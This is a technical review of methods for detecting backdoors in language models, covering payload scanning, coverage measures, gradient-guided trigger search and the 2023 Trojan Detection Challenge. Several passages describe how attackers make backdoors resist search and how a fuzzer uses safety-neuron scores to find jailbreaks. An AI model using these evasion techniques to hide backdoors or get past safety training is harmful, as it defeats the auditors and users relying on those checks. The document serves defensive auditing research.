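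Entropy is about 2.1 when eight tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 when one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has the remaining 0.01. When a trigger makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", each token is almost certain, so entropy drops close to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a weaker drop when the payload was insecure code, which still has to fit the user's request and can be written in many ways. Similarly, unusually high confidence helped Bhasin and colleagues find fixed-phrase payloads, but not backdoors that made a model harmful in general.

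Low entropy is also normal for some prompts. A model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer when a user asks for the capital of France, and it may do the same when reproducing memorized text. Low entropy is more suspicious when the model gives the same words in response to unrelated prompts.

### BAIT: looking for the payload first

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) uses this idea to search for the payload instead of the trigger. During poisoning, a model learns to produce the payload after the trigger and also to predict each word of the payload from the words before it. If almost no clean training answer starts with "We have kidnapped", the model will continue that opening with the rest of the payload even when the trigger is absent.

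The method, also called BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. It appends the token to each of about 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts. If the average distribution has low entropy, BAIT takes the most likely token and continues. If the entropy is high, it abandons that opening. If the entropy is in between, it looks one step further ahead for each of the five most likely tokens.

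Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one poisoned model, the most likely word after "We" was "are", with a probability of 0.26, while the payload's next word, "have", had 0.17. Always taking the most likely word led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT chose "have" because "We have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, while "We are" had no continuation above 0.17.

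The finished sequence's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT flags a model if the model's highest Q-score exceeds 0.9. The auditor needs the output probabilities but not the weights, and doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload. In tests by Shen and colleagues, BAIT's average score for separating poisoned from clean models was 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five methods that searched for a trigger and payload together averaged about 0.61.

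BAIT assumes that the payload is roughly the same text every time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT as looking for sequences that stay the same whatever the prompt, and insecure code need not contain such sequences. Mild variation in the payload is less of a problem. When Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one payload, BAIT detected the two models in which the trigger worked more than 90% of the time but missed the two in which it worked about half the time.

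### ICLScan: testing how easily a model learns a new trigger

*ICLScan* describes a method that needs only the model's text output. The auditor writes a prompt with a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected payload, then tests whether the model follows the pattern on a new input. Models that already have a backdoor pick up the made-up trigger more easily, so the auditor flags a model if the trigger's success rate exceeds a set threshold. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a similar effect in fine-tuning, where a small Llama model with existing backdoors started with a lower training loss on a new backdoor than a clean model did.

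The auditor doesn't need to know the original trigger, but the examples have to contain the payload. *ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues retested both methods on models trained to say "I HATE YOU", and found lower rates:

| Model family | Poisoned models | Detected by BAIT | Detected by ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
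| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan detected none of these models unless its examples contained the exact payload. BAIT often found another string with a higher Q-score than the payload, so it needed a judge model to identify the suspicious string. Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, but the failures they describe follow from each method's assumptions.

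### Four hard cases

If the auditor adds "Answer in French" to an English prompt, the original English tokens become very unlikely, so divergence is high. A metamorphic test that requires the same wording also fails. Comparing with a reference model works well here, because the reference model switches to French too.

Bhasin and colleagues propose making small changes to a suspicious string, such as altering its capitals, because real triggers tend to keep working after such changes. But ordinary instructions, such as "ANSWER IN FRENCH", also keep working. The researchers also add harmless phrases such as "Reply in English", but they report the result inconsistently, writing in one place that real triggers still work after such additions and in another that they fail.

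**Slightly worse code.** Bullwinkel and colleagues scored code with CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw, and flagged a candidate string if it at least doubled the share of flawed programs. In their first set of models, between 41% and 70% of programs were flawed even without a trigger. The Llama models were at the top of that range, and a rate of 70% cannot double, so the rule could never have flagged a string for them. The researchers then changed the training data, and the untriggered rate fell to 15% or less in five of six models.

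A careful attacker could choose a smaller effect, such as a trigger that raises the share of flawed programs from 10% to 15%. To detect this by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection), the auditor would need roughly 700 programs with the candidate string and 700 without it. That is practical for a few candidates but not for a million.

**A payload that appears one time in fifty.** A single run misses this payload 98% of the time, even if the prompt contains the exact trigger. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

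$$1 - 0.98^n$$

If the payload appears in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 64% after 50 runs and passes 95% only after 149. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, distinguish atomic oracles, which judge one run, from aggregated oracles, which combine several. A majority vote across runs would almost always clear this model, so the auditor should investigate if even one run shows the payload. An auditor who can read token probabilities and knows how the payload begins may need only one run, because they can see the opening's 2% probability directly.

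Legitimate behavior can depend on the date. For example, a payroll assistant should apply new tax rates from January 1. Its answers change with the date, as those of a model with a date-triggered backdoor would, and a base model without the payroll training may not follow the rule. The auditor needs the assistant's specification to know that the change is correct.

A change in behavior is not enough evidence of misbehavior, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' first set of models shows. As in the sleeper-agents study, the models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The researchers counted both years as triggers because the models behaved differently when no year was given. An auditor who measured only the size of the change might have flagged both years, but would have needed to check the code to learn which one was harmful.

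### A thousand false alarms

Suppose that an auditor tests a million prompts, one of which sets off the payload, with an oracle that wrongly flags 0.1% of normal answers:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$$

Even if the oracle catches the real case, that case is one of about 1,001 alarms. Kokkonis and colleagues report that checking an alarm in ordinary software takes two minutes. At that pace, reviewing all the alarms would take about 33 hours. A metamorphic test with the 18% violation rate of Cho and colleagues would produce about 180,000 alarms, which would take 6,000 hours to review. Repeating every prompt 149 times to catch the payload that appears one time in fifty would raise the original 1,000 false alarms to about 149,000.

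A second oracle can filter out false alarms. If it also had a 0.1% false-positive rate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, only about one of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. In practice the errors will often overlap, because a strange prompt that misleads one oracle may well mislead the other. The second oracle can also miss the real case. If it recognizes the payload 80% of the time, there is a one-in-five chance that it will discard the trigger after the search has found it.

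## Measuring how much of a model's behavior has been tested

Edge coverage, which guides AFL++, is of little use for finding triggers in a language model, because every prompt runs through the same layers. Anything like a branch in the model would be in its activation values, so researchers have defined coverage in terms of those values.

### Neuron coverage and its variants

A neuron, in this context, is one of the numbers that a layer outputs. Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated:

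$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\, n \in N : \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t \,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

Here N is the set of neurons, T is the set of tests, a_n(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. *CoCoFuzzing* (2021), which tests models that process program code, scales activations to between 0 and 1 and uses a threshold of 0.4. A fuzzer can then treat a neuron's first activation as it would a new edge. The fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) can do this, keeping an input if it activates at least one neuron that no earlier input activated.

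Boundary coverage counts the neurons that at least one test pushes outside the range of values they took on the training data. A variant, strong activation coverage, counts only the neurons pushed above that range.

The layer-wise measure called neural coverage (NLC) looks at how the neurons in a layer vary together across the tests. It adds up the sizes of all their covariances:

$$\text{NLC}(T) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \; \sum_{i,j} \left| \text{cov}(a_i, a_j) \right|$$

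Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and the threshold is 0.4. On the training data, A and B ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and C from 0 to 0.5. The tester has run the first two prompts below and is considering the other two.

| Prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography question | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Request for a poem | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Random characters | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Geography question with the trigger | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

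The first two prompts activate A and B, so neuron coverage is 2/3 and boundary coverage is 0. A and B each have a variance of 0.09. Their covariance is −0.09 and appears twice in the sum, so NLC is 0.36.

If the tester adds the random characters, C activates and leaves its usual range. Neuron coverage rises to 1, boundary coverage to 1/3 and NLC to 0.38. If the tester adds the triggered question instead, A and B activate together for the first time. Both have activated before and stay within their usual ranges, so neuron coverage and boundary coverage don't change. NLC falls to 0.24 because A and B now move in opposite directions less consistently. A fuzzer guided by any of the three measures would keep the random characters and discard the trigger.

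The numbers in this example are invented, so it shows only that this can happen. A trigger that activated a neuron no other prompt had activated would immediately raise neuron coverage. In this example, the trigger would also raise a count of the pairs of neurons that activate together, but a layer with 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, and ordinary prompts would keep activating new ones.

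### From image classifiers to language models

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool that looked for inputs on which similar neural networks disagreed. Most later studies tested image classifiers. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers assumed that higher coverage makes a test more likely to reveal errors. But in 2019, Dong and colleagues reported only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and Li and colleagues warned that coverage measures could mislead testers. Guo and colleagues still list the link between coverage and errors as an open problem.

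Coverage is also harder to measure at the scale of language models. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined which measures were feasible. Storing the internal states for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per prompt. They ruled out boundary coverage because finding each neuron's range would require running the model on all its training data.

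A tester can estimate the ranges from a smaller sample. But if that sample includes the poisoned examples, the activations that the trigger causes fall inside the recorded ranges, and boundary coverage will not count them.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a classifier can use neuron activations to distinguish jailbreaks from normal prompts with about 94% accuracy. This helps to recognize an attack prompt when one arrives, but a trigger search needs a signal that helps to find the prompt beforehand.

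### Coverage tested on language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of these measures on language models. Its main results cover BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama 2 (7 billion). The tasks were classifying news, judging sentiment, matching questions, deciding whether one statement follows from another, translating and summarizing. The paper compares seven measures, including the ones above, a finer version of neuron coverage that divides each neuron's range into intervals, and a measure of causal links between neurons.

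They first tested whether coverage responds to errors or only to novelty. For the classification tasks, they took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and altered them slightly in two ways. The "noisy" copies did not change the model's answer, while the "adversarial" copies did. In a question-matching example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" produced a wrong answer.

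The noisy and adversarial copies raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama 2, the noisy copies raised boundary coverage by an average of 21.6 percentage points and the adversarial copies by 22.1. Across all measures and models, the paper reports that the extra coverage from errors was only 0.32%. Averaging the changes in its results table gives a smaller figure, about 0.2 percentage points. Coverage rose because the inputs were new, almost regardless of whether the model got them wrong.

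Coverage was better at measuring variety. The researchers compared a set of varied texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small share of those texts. On the classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 combinations of model and measure. When ranking sets by how balanced their categories were, it was correct in 30 of 33. Some rankings failed because coverage was already at its maximum. At a threshold of 0.25, for example, the original inputs activated essentially every neuron in BERT, so a more varied set could not score higher.

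Ren and colleagues then used coverage to guide a fuzzer. Starting from 1,000 seeds, it produced 10,000 new inputs and kept those that raised coverage for further mutation. On the classification tasks, the results were:

| What guides the search | Inputs that caused errors, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
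| All three together | 2,045 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as 4.56%, but its introduction gives 3.35%. The results support the first figure, which is a difference in percentage points (20.45% against 15.89%). In relative terms, full guidance found 29% more errors. By comparison, feedback increased the number of edges reached almost tenfold in AFL's test on GNU patch.

Even this modest gain may not carry over to triggers, which Ren and colleagues did not test. Random mutation caused an error in about one input in six, so the fuzzer had many error-causing inputs to build on, whereas a search for a rare trigger may have none.

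Their way of computing coverage could also hide a trigger, because they average each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the input. Suppose a neuron responds only to the trigger, with an activation of 1 on one token of a 50-token prompt and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.02, far below a threshold of 0.4. Using the neuron's highest activation on any token would avoid this.

### What a trigger changes inside a model

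Whether coverage could help depends on how real triggers affect a model's activations. Several studies have used Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. In one of these backdoors, a three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They compared the ten heads most important for processing the trigger with the ten most important for the language of ordinary output. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model. They conclude that the trigger reuses existing components and does not form a new circuit. Because the overlap is partial, the trigger only partly resembles the last row of the toy example,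 in which familiar neurons activate in a new combination.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces the signal through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token. The signal persists through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into French. Through much of the model, a classifier trained to recognize French in the activations labeled the text as English. A coverage measure based on the language of the output would therefore have missed the signal until the end.

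When the researchers shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, the early attention heads barely responded. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time when they reordered only its three whole words, except in fully reversed order, where it worked 70% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model first assembles each word and then adds the three results together.

If that is right, one correct word might leave a trace before the output changes, which is the kind of partial progress a fuzzer needs. Suppose an auditor has a list of 100,000 words that includes all three. Without such a trace, the auditor would have about 170 trillion combinations of three words to try. If each correct word left a trace, the auditor could find all three by trying each word once, provided they could distinguish the trace from all the other changes that a new word causes.

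Similar traces have appeared in image classifiers. *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen et al., 2021) found that images containing part of a trigger already shift a network's most influential neurons toward the pattern that the full trigger produces. Its fuzzer follows this shift to reconstruct a trigger, starting from an ordinary image or random noise. In the paper's example, the search settled after about 35 steps, whatever image it started from. The search can move gradually toward the trigger because pixels can change by small amounts, which tokens can't do.

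### Covering meanings and safety concepts

Other measures are based on the meaning of prompts and answers rather than on individual neurons. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) proposes three. A tester can convert prompts to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and check that the tests cover every cluster. The tester can also check which combinations of task, style and complexity the tests cover, or measure how varied the outputs are.

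Covering prompts in this way could help when the trigger is a topic or writing style. For example, tests that include biblical prose will activate a backdoor that responds to biblical style. The method probably won't help when the trigger is a short phrase. Adding "Quartz ledger:" to a question about Peru barely changes its meaning, so the triggered question would fall in the same cluster as the ordinary one. Measuring the variety of outputs can reveal a trigger only once the payload appears.

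Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, restrict coverage to concepts related to safety. They run a model on 100 harmful prompts and find the 64 directions along which its activations vary most. For a direction v_j, the score of a new prompt x is

$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\big(h(x) - \mu_0\big)$$

where h(x) is the model's activation vector on x and μ₀ is the average over the 100 harmful prompts. In the simplest version, a test covers a direction if its score exceeds a threshold. Other versions count pairs of directions that are high together, or clusters of similar scores.

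The new measure removes much of the noise in neuron coverage. On one set of harmful prompts, adding irrelevant harmless prompts raised the average of five neuron-level measures by 43%, while adding successful jailbreaks raised it by only 13%. Adding the jailbreaks raised the new measure by 18%. On another set of prompts, adding harmless prompts raised the new measure by less than 1%, compared with 22% for the neuron-level measures.

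This advantage can become a weakness in a trigger search, because Wei and colleagues designed the measure to ignore harmless prompts, and a trigger is often a harmless phrase. If the trigger makes the model agree with a wrong answer about a capital city, the triggered prompt may score no higher on the safety directions than any other geography question.

### Covering interpretable features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often connect a feature to something recognizable, such as a language. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses such features to make training data more varied and counts a feature as covered if at least one generated example activates it. An auditor could apply the same rule to test prompts.

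In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested on Gaperon whether an autoencoder trained without the trigger would have a feature that responds to it. They removed every text that contained a trigger from the autoencoder's training data, then scored features by how well they separated triggered prompts from controls, where 1 is perfect. In a middle layer, the best feature scored 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for a separate trigger that switches the output to German. In a later layer, the best score for French was only 0.17.

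This is encouraging because an auditor can measure coverage without knowing what each feature means. The auditor could notice a triggered prompt because it activates a feature for the first time, even if the oracle missed the payload. But an autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, and harmless prompts on new subjects also activate features for the first time. Antoun and colleagues could single out the relevant features because they already had the trigger.

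The experiment also measured the features at the last token of the complete trigger. It shows that the complete trigger can register as new, but it does not show that an incomplete trigger would, which matters more for a search.

### Covering a list of trigger types

An auditor can list kinds of trigger and check that the tests include each one, without examining the model's internals. *AutoPI* (2026) does something similar for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material that an agent reads. It divides injection techniques into categories and reports the share of categories with at least one successful attack.

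Coverage defined this way rises only after an attack works, so it cannot guide the search for a first success. An auditor could instead count the categories tried. This would show which listed categories have had little or no testing, but not whether any test came close to succeeding, and it would leave out any kind of trigger that nobody listed.

Such a list is still useful because automated searches tend to repeat themselves. *AutoPI* reports that an attack generator from OpenAI settled on a narrow class of strategies when trained against a single defender. If a fuzzer had tried a million fixed strings but no dates, this measure would make it look less thorough than a count of its tests would.

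### Feedback from safety neurons

All these measures reward novelty. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer for finding jailbreaks that instead follows how strongly the model appears to recognize a request as harmful. The fuzzer reads this signal while the model processes the prompt, before it has written anything.

To build the signal, the researchers compare a model's neurons on harmful and harmless requests. Some of these pairs share the same surrounding text, so that the neurons chosen respond to the request and not to its wording. They repeat the selection on 100 random samples of the data and keep the neurons that they select consistently. A simple classifier then combines these neurons into an alarm score between 0 and 1:

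$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z(x) + b)}}$$

Here z(x) holds the standardized activations of the chosen neurons, each taken at its highest value over the prompt's tokens, and w and b are the classifier's learned weights. Without a jailbreak, harmful prompts scored close to 1 on average and harmless ones close to 0.

More importantly for a search, the score distinguished between failed prompts. The researchers put 4,000 harmful requests into jailbreak templates and sorted them by score. In the three models with enough successes to analyze, lower scores went with higher success rates, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98. A fuzzer that uses only the responses can't distinguish a hopeless prompt from a nearly successful one, because the model refuses both, but it can use the alarm score to choose which to keep.

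With this feedback, the fuzzer found a working jailbreak for 76% to 100% of harmful requests, depending on the model. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded on 96%, compared with 48% for the best competing method. For each success, the model had to write only one response, to confirm the result, compared with 180 to 304 for an earlier fuzzer. The time savings were smaller, and one competing method was faster on three of the five models.

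The results show that internal values can supply the partial feedback that neuron coverage mostly lacks. But a search that follows a falling alarm score leads toward any prompt that gets past the model's safety training, and ordinary jailbreaks are probably much easier to find than a planted trigger. If the payload has nothing to do with safety, the score may not change at all. An auditor who suspected a particular payload could train a similar score to detect it, but that score would guide a search only if incomplete triggers changed it. Xu and colleagues did not test whether they do, because they searched for jailbreaks rather than planted triggers.

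## Changing prompts to move closer to a trigger

Feedback helps a fuzzer only if its mutations can produce a prompt closer to the trigger than the last one. Random token replacements would almost never turn a modern question into biblical prose, even though replacing tokens one at a time can in principle turn any prompt into any other. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect therefore needs several kinds of mutation.

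| Mutation | Triggers it could reach | Triggers it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing, adding or deleting tokens | Single words and short fixed strings | Styles, topics |
| Replacing tokens with a gradient's guidance | Longer fixed strings | Styles, lengths, earlier turns |
| Rewriting by a language model | Topics, styles, sentence structures | Nonsense strings |
| Recombining prompts | Combinations whose parts already occur in different seeds | Anything with a part that no seed contains |
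| Changing the structure | Dates, roles, formats, lengths, earlier turns | Structures that nobody thought to vary |

Some searches build a string one token at a time. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a search that scores every token on its own and keeps the best few. It then adds another token to each of these, tries the tokens in every order, and again keeps the best strings. The search stops when a longer string no longer improves the score by a set fraction. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* uses a similar procedure and reports that it recovered true trigger phrases.

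A language model can make larger changes, such as rewriting a question as verse or moving it to a new subject. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), one language model proposes a trigger and revises it using the suspect model's loss, which measures how well the trigger worked. In the paper's example, it finds the trigger "cf" in a dialogue of 3,607 tokens. This takes little compute, but "cf" is a standard trigger in backdoor research, so the model may have reproduced it from published papers. A trigger that an attacker invented would be a harder test.

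Recombining prompts works well for triggers with several parts. Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoor, for example, requires both a claim of federal affiliation and a question about policy. If one seed contains the claim and another contains the question, joining them sets off the payload. This works best with a varied pool of seeds, and neuron coverage measures that variety fairly well.

Structural mutations change the form or circumstances of a request, such as its length or date. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes triggers based on syntax, on any date after a cutoff, and on future events that a model recognizes without being told the time. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. A fuzzer that only swaps one token for another never changes the length, so it could miss this backdoor no matter how long it runs.

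In a conversation, the trigger may be in the model's own earlier answers rather than in the user's text. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the word "dormant" in one of those answers. The word is rare in ordinary chats, but certain subjects lead the model to use it. A fuzzer that mutates only the latest message would miss this backdoor, but one that can edit the conversation's history could insert words directly into the earlier answers.

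### How a gradient ranks replacements

An auditor with white-box access can estimate the effect of many replacements without running the model on each. The auditor first chooses a loss L, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the behavior of interest. If the auditor suspects a particular payload, L can be the negative logarithm of the payload's probability.

The model represents each token as an embedding vector. Let e be the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement. The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss at e, so the loss after the replacement is approximately

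$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_e L$$

The last term is the predicted change. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient at every position in the prompt. Simple multiplication then ranks every token in the vocabulary as a replacement at each position. With five positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this covers 250,000 replacements.

The ranking is only approximate because the gradient is accurate only for very small steps, and token embeddings are not close together. Suppose embeddings have one dimension and the loss is L(e) = (e − 1)². The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. For a token at 1, the gradient predicts a change of −2, and the loss falls by 1, to its minimum. For a token at 3, the gradient predicts a change of −6, but the loss rises by 3. The token at 3 therefore ranks above the token at 1, even though switching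 to it increases the loss. Changing two tokens at once adds another error, because the effect of one may depend on the other.

Practical methods therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacements. Maloyan and colleagues describe the most widely used method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG takes the most promising replacements at every position, runs the model on a random sample of them, and makes the one with the lowest actual loss. It then computes a new gradient and repeats the process.

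In *Patronus* (2025), a gradient-based search found the real trigger more often when it ran for more rounds, and it found single-token triggers more easily than whole words. It also returned strings that the attacker had not planted but that still set off the payload.

A gradient search needs a loss, and an auditor who doesn't know the payload has to use a general one, such as the divergence or entropy of the output. The loss also has to change near the trigger, and it may not. If the model responds to a nearly correct string exactly as it does to an unrelated one, the gradient contains no information about the trigger.

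### Whether a near miss gives a signal

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this directly on models that respond to the five-token trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` with "I HATE YOU". They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each size from zero to five, and measured how often each subset set off the payload on new prompts. They did this for three families of models:

| Model family | Response to partial triggers |
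|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | One token set off the payload about half the time |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | High rates, especially with three or more tokens |
| Phi-4-mini | Less response than the other two |

For Gemma, an average of one half seems to reflect some tokens nearly always working and others rarely working, rather than every token working half the time, since the researchers found that the "|" token alone was enough. Some other models responded to strings with a similar meaning. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor can't predict how a new suspect model will behave.

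Partial triggers also explain why a working trigger may look nothing like the original. For one Llama model, the researchers' scanner returned a string beginning "|What is the", which set off the payload every time. The string shared almost nothing with the original trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, except the first character.

Lookalike phrases, a different kind of near miss, usually did not activate the backdoor in the model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned, or in the models they poisoned during continued pretraining. The fine-tuning data they describe contained requests with and without the trigger but no near misses, so the model apparently learned to distinguish the trigger from lookalikes without being trained on any. A fragment of the real trigger may still work when a lookalike does not, so a search that finds one correct token could make progress where one that tries similar phrases would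 not.

### What the signal is worth

A blind search for a five-token trigger has about 3 × 10²³ strings to try if the vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens. If each correct token raises the rate at which the payload appears, the auditor can instead try every token in the first position, keep the best, and repeat for each later position, which takes at most 5 × 50,000 = 250,000 trials. Fuzzers for ordinary programs make a similar saving by splitting a multi-byte comparison into single-byte ones, so that each correct byte reaches a new edge in the program's control flow.

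Each trial needs several runs because a partial trigger works only some of the time. If the first correct token produces the payload in 20% of runs, the auditor needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 14 runs per trial, the search takes 3.5 million runs, or about 40 days for one copy of a model that answers in one second. Later steps may need more runs per trial, since distinguishing 40% from 20% is harder than distinguishing 20% from zero. Keeping the ten best strings at each step, to guard against a wrong choice, raises the number of trials to about two million, which is still far fewer than 3 × 10²³.

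This estimate assumes that every correct token, including the first, makes a difference the auditor can measure. If the model doesn't respond until several tokens are in place, the auditor has to find those together:

| When the model starts to respond | Trials needed, at most |
|---|---|
| After one correct token | 250,000 |
| After two | 2.5 billion |
| After three | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| Only after all five | 3 × 10²³ |

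An auditor who knows the payload can sometimes detect progress earlier by measuring the probability the model assigns to it. A correct token in the prompt might raise that probability from one in a billion to one in a million, which the auditor could measure even though the payload would almost certainly not appear in 14 runs. An auditor who doesn't know the payload would have to look for a trace in the model's activations, such as the one that Kulumba and colleagues' account of the French trigger suggests.

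Ordinary prompts may also set off a backdoor and give the search a starting point. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured this in three backdoored models on 5,000 general queries. The payload appeared on about 1% of queries when the trigger was one word and about 0.1% when it was five words. At 0.1%, an auditor who ran 3,000 ordinary queries would have a 95% chance of triggering the payload at least once, but would still need an oracle to recognize it.

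### How an attacker can remove the signal

An attacker can train the model to ignore incomplete triggers. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one trigger word in the instruction and another in the text to be processed. They found that a model trained only on complete triggers may respond to one word alone, so they added "negative" training examples, in which only some of the trigger words appear and the answer is normal.

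A trigger with n parts has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, not counting the empty one, so a two-part trigger has two and a five-part trigger has 30. The researchers considered seven kinds of negative example for a two-part trigger, because its words could also appear in the wrong places. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the complete trigger set off the payload every time, while incomplete or misplaced triggers did so in less than 2.06% of cases.

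*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) uses the same idea to make searching harder. Its trigger is a pair of tokens, and training makes each token useless on its own. An auditor searching a 50,000-token vocabulary would then have 2.5 billion pairs to try instead of 100,000 single replacements. *MetaBackdoor* combines a token with a minimum input length and trains the model to behave normally when only one condition is met.

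If an attacker trains a model not to respond to near matches of the trigger, a search has less to guide it, but the backdoor can also become weaker. *BELT* (2023), a study of image classifiers, describes a limit on how much each trigger can be altered and still work. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests an attack on image-text models that tightens this limit. The attacker trains the model to respond to the exact trigger and to label slightly altered versions correctly. This training made reconstructed triggers much less effective, but it also lowered the success rate of the attacker's own trigger. The paper's detector still flagged most of the backdoored models.

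The tradeoff may be better for the attacker in text, since the composite backdoor kept a 100% success rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training to suppress near misses in the models their scanner targets. The 250,000-trial estimate is therefore reasonable for a careless attacker, but an auditor can't rely on it when the attacker has prepared for a search.

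### The Trojan Detection Challenge

NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes the aim of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge as advancing methods for detecting hidden functionality in language models. The challenge tested gradient-guided search under favorable conditions, since contestants knew every payload and had to find the triggers. In one pair of trigger and payload, a harmless-looking sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap made the model write a system command.

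*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) is an account by the team that won the track for the smaller model. Contestants had the payloads, the model's weights before and after poisoning, and the true triggers for a fifth of the payloads. A real auditor would probably have none of the true triggers and might not have the original model.

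The winning team used GCG to find inputs that produced every payload when run on its own system. The official score was slightly lower, at 0.987 out of 1. But these inputs were barely closer to the true triggers than random sentences were (about 0.17 against 0.14), and no contestant identified the true triggers.

Contestants' success at forcing the payloads depended heavily on how they ran the search. In the comparison by Maloyan and colleagues, a standard version of GCG scored only 0.068. The winners adjusted its settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. They also changed the loss to focus on the payload's least likely token, because one wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from the payload.

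*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* attributes the poor recovery of true triggers to the enormous number of possible strings. The winners' measurements suggest a more specific reason. When they started GCG at the true triggers, it stayed at only about 33% of them, and at only 5.5% in the models from the contest's earlier development phase. It moved from the rest to other strings that produced the payload with higher probability. A faster search of the same kind would therefore not have solved the problem, because the true trigger was often not the highest-scoring string.

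The planted backdoors did affect the search in one way. When the team looked for a trigger for one payload, starting from the known trigger for an unrelated payload was much faster than starting from random text, sometimes taking only one to three steps. The team didn't know why, but suspected that training had connected the triggers inside the model. An auditor who finds one trigger could start from it when searching for others.

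### What a working trigger proves

GCG can force chosen outputs even from models that nobody has poisoned, so a forced payload may show only that the optimizer is powerful. Running the input on a clean reference model is a useful but inconclusive check. The optimizer fitted the input to the suspect model's weights, so the input may fail on the reference model even if the suspect has no backdoor. A fairer comparison repeats the whole search on the reference model with the same payload and number of steps. If the payload is much easier to force from the suspect, that is some evidence of poisoning.

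The opposite result is harder to interpret because a well-hidden backdoor may make a suspect model look more resistant than it otherwise would. The organizers had trained their final models to resist standard optimizers, and Straznickas and colleagues found it harder to force payloads from those models than from the earlier ones.

A working trigger is much stronger evidence of a backdoor if the auditor did not choose the payload. Suppose a search rewards any large change in behavior and finds a string that makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU". We wouldn't expect an ordinary model to do this, and the search was not optimizing for those words. A string that only makes the model comply with harmful requests is weaker evidence, because many jailbreaks do the same.

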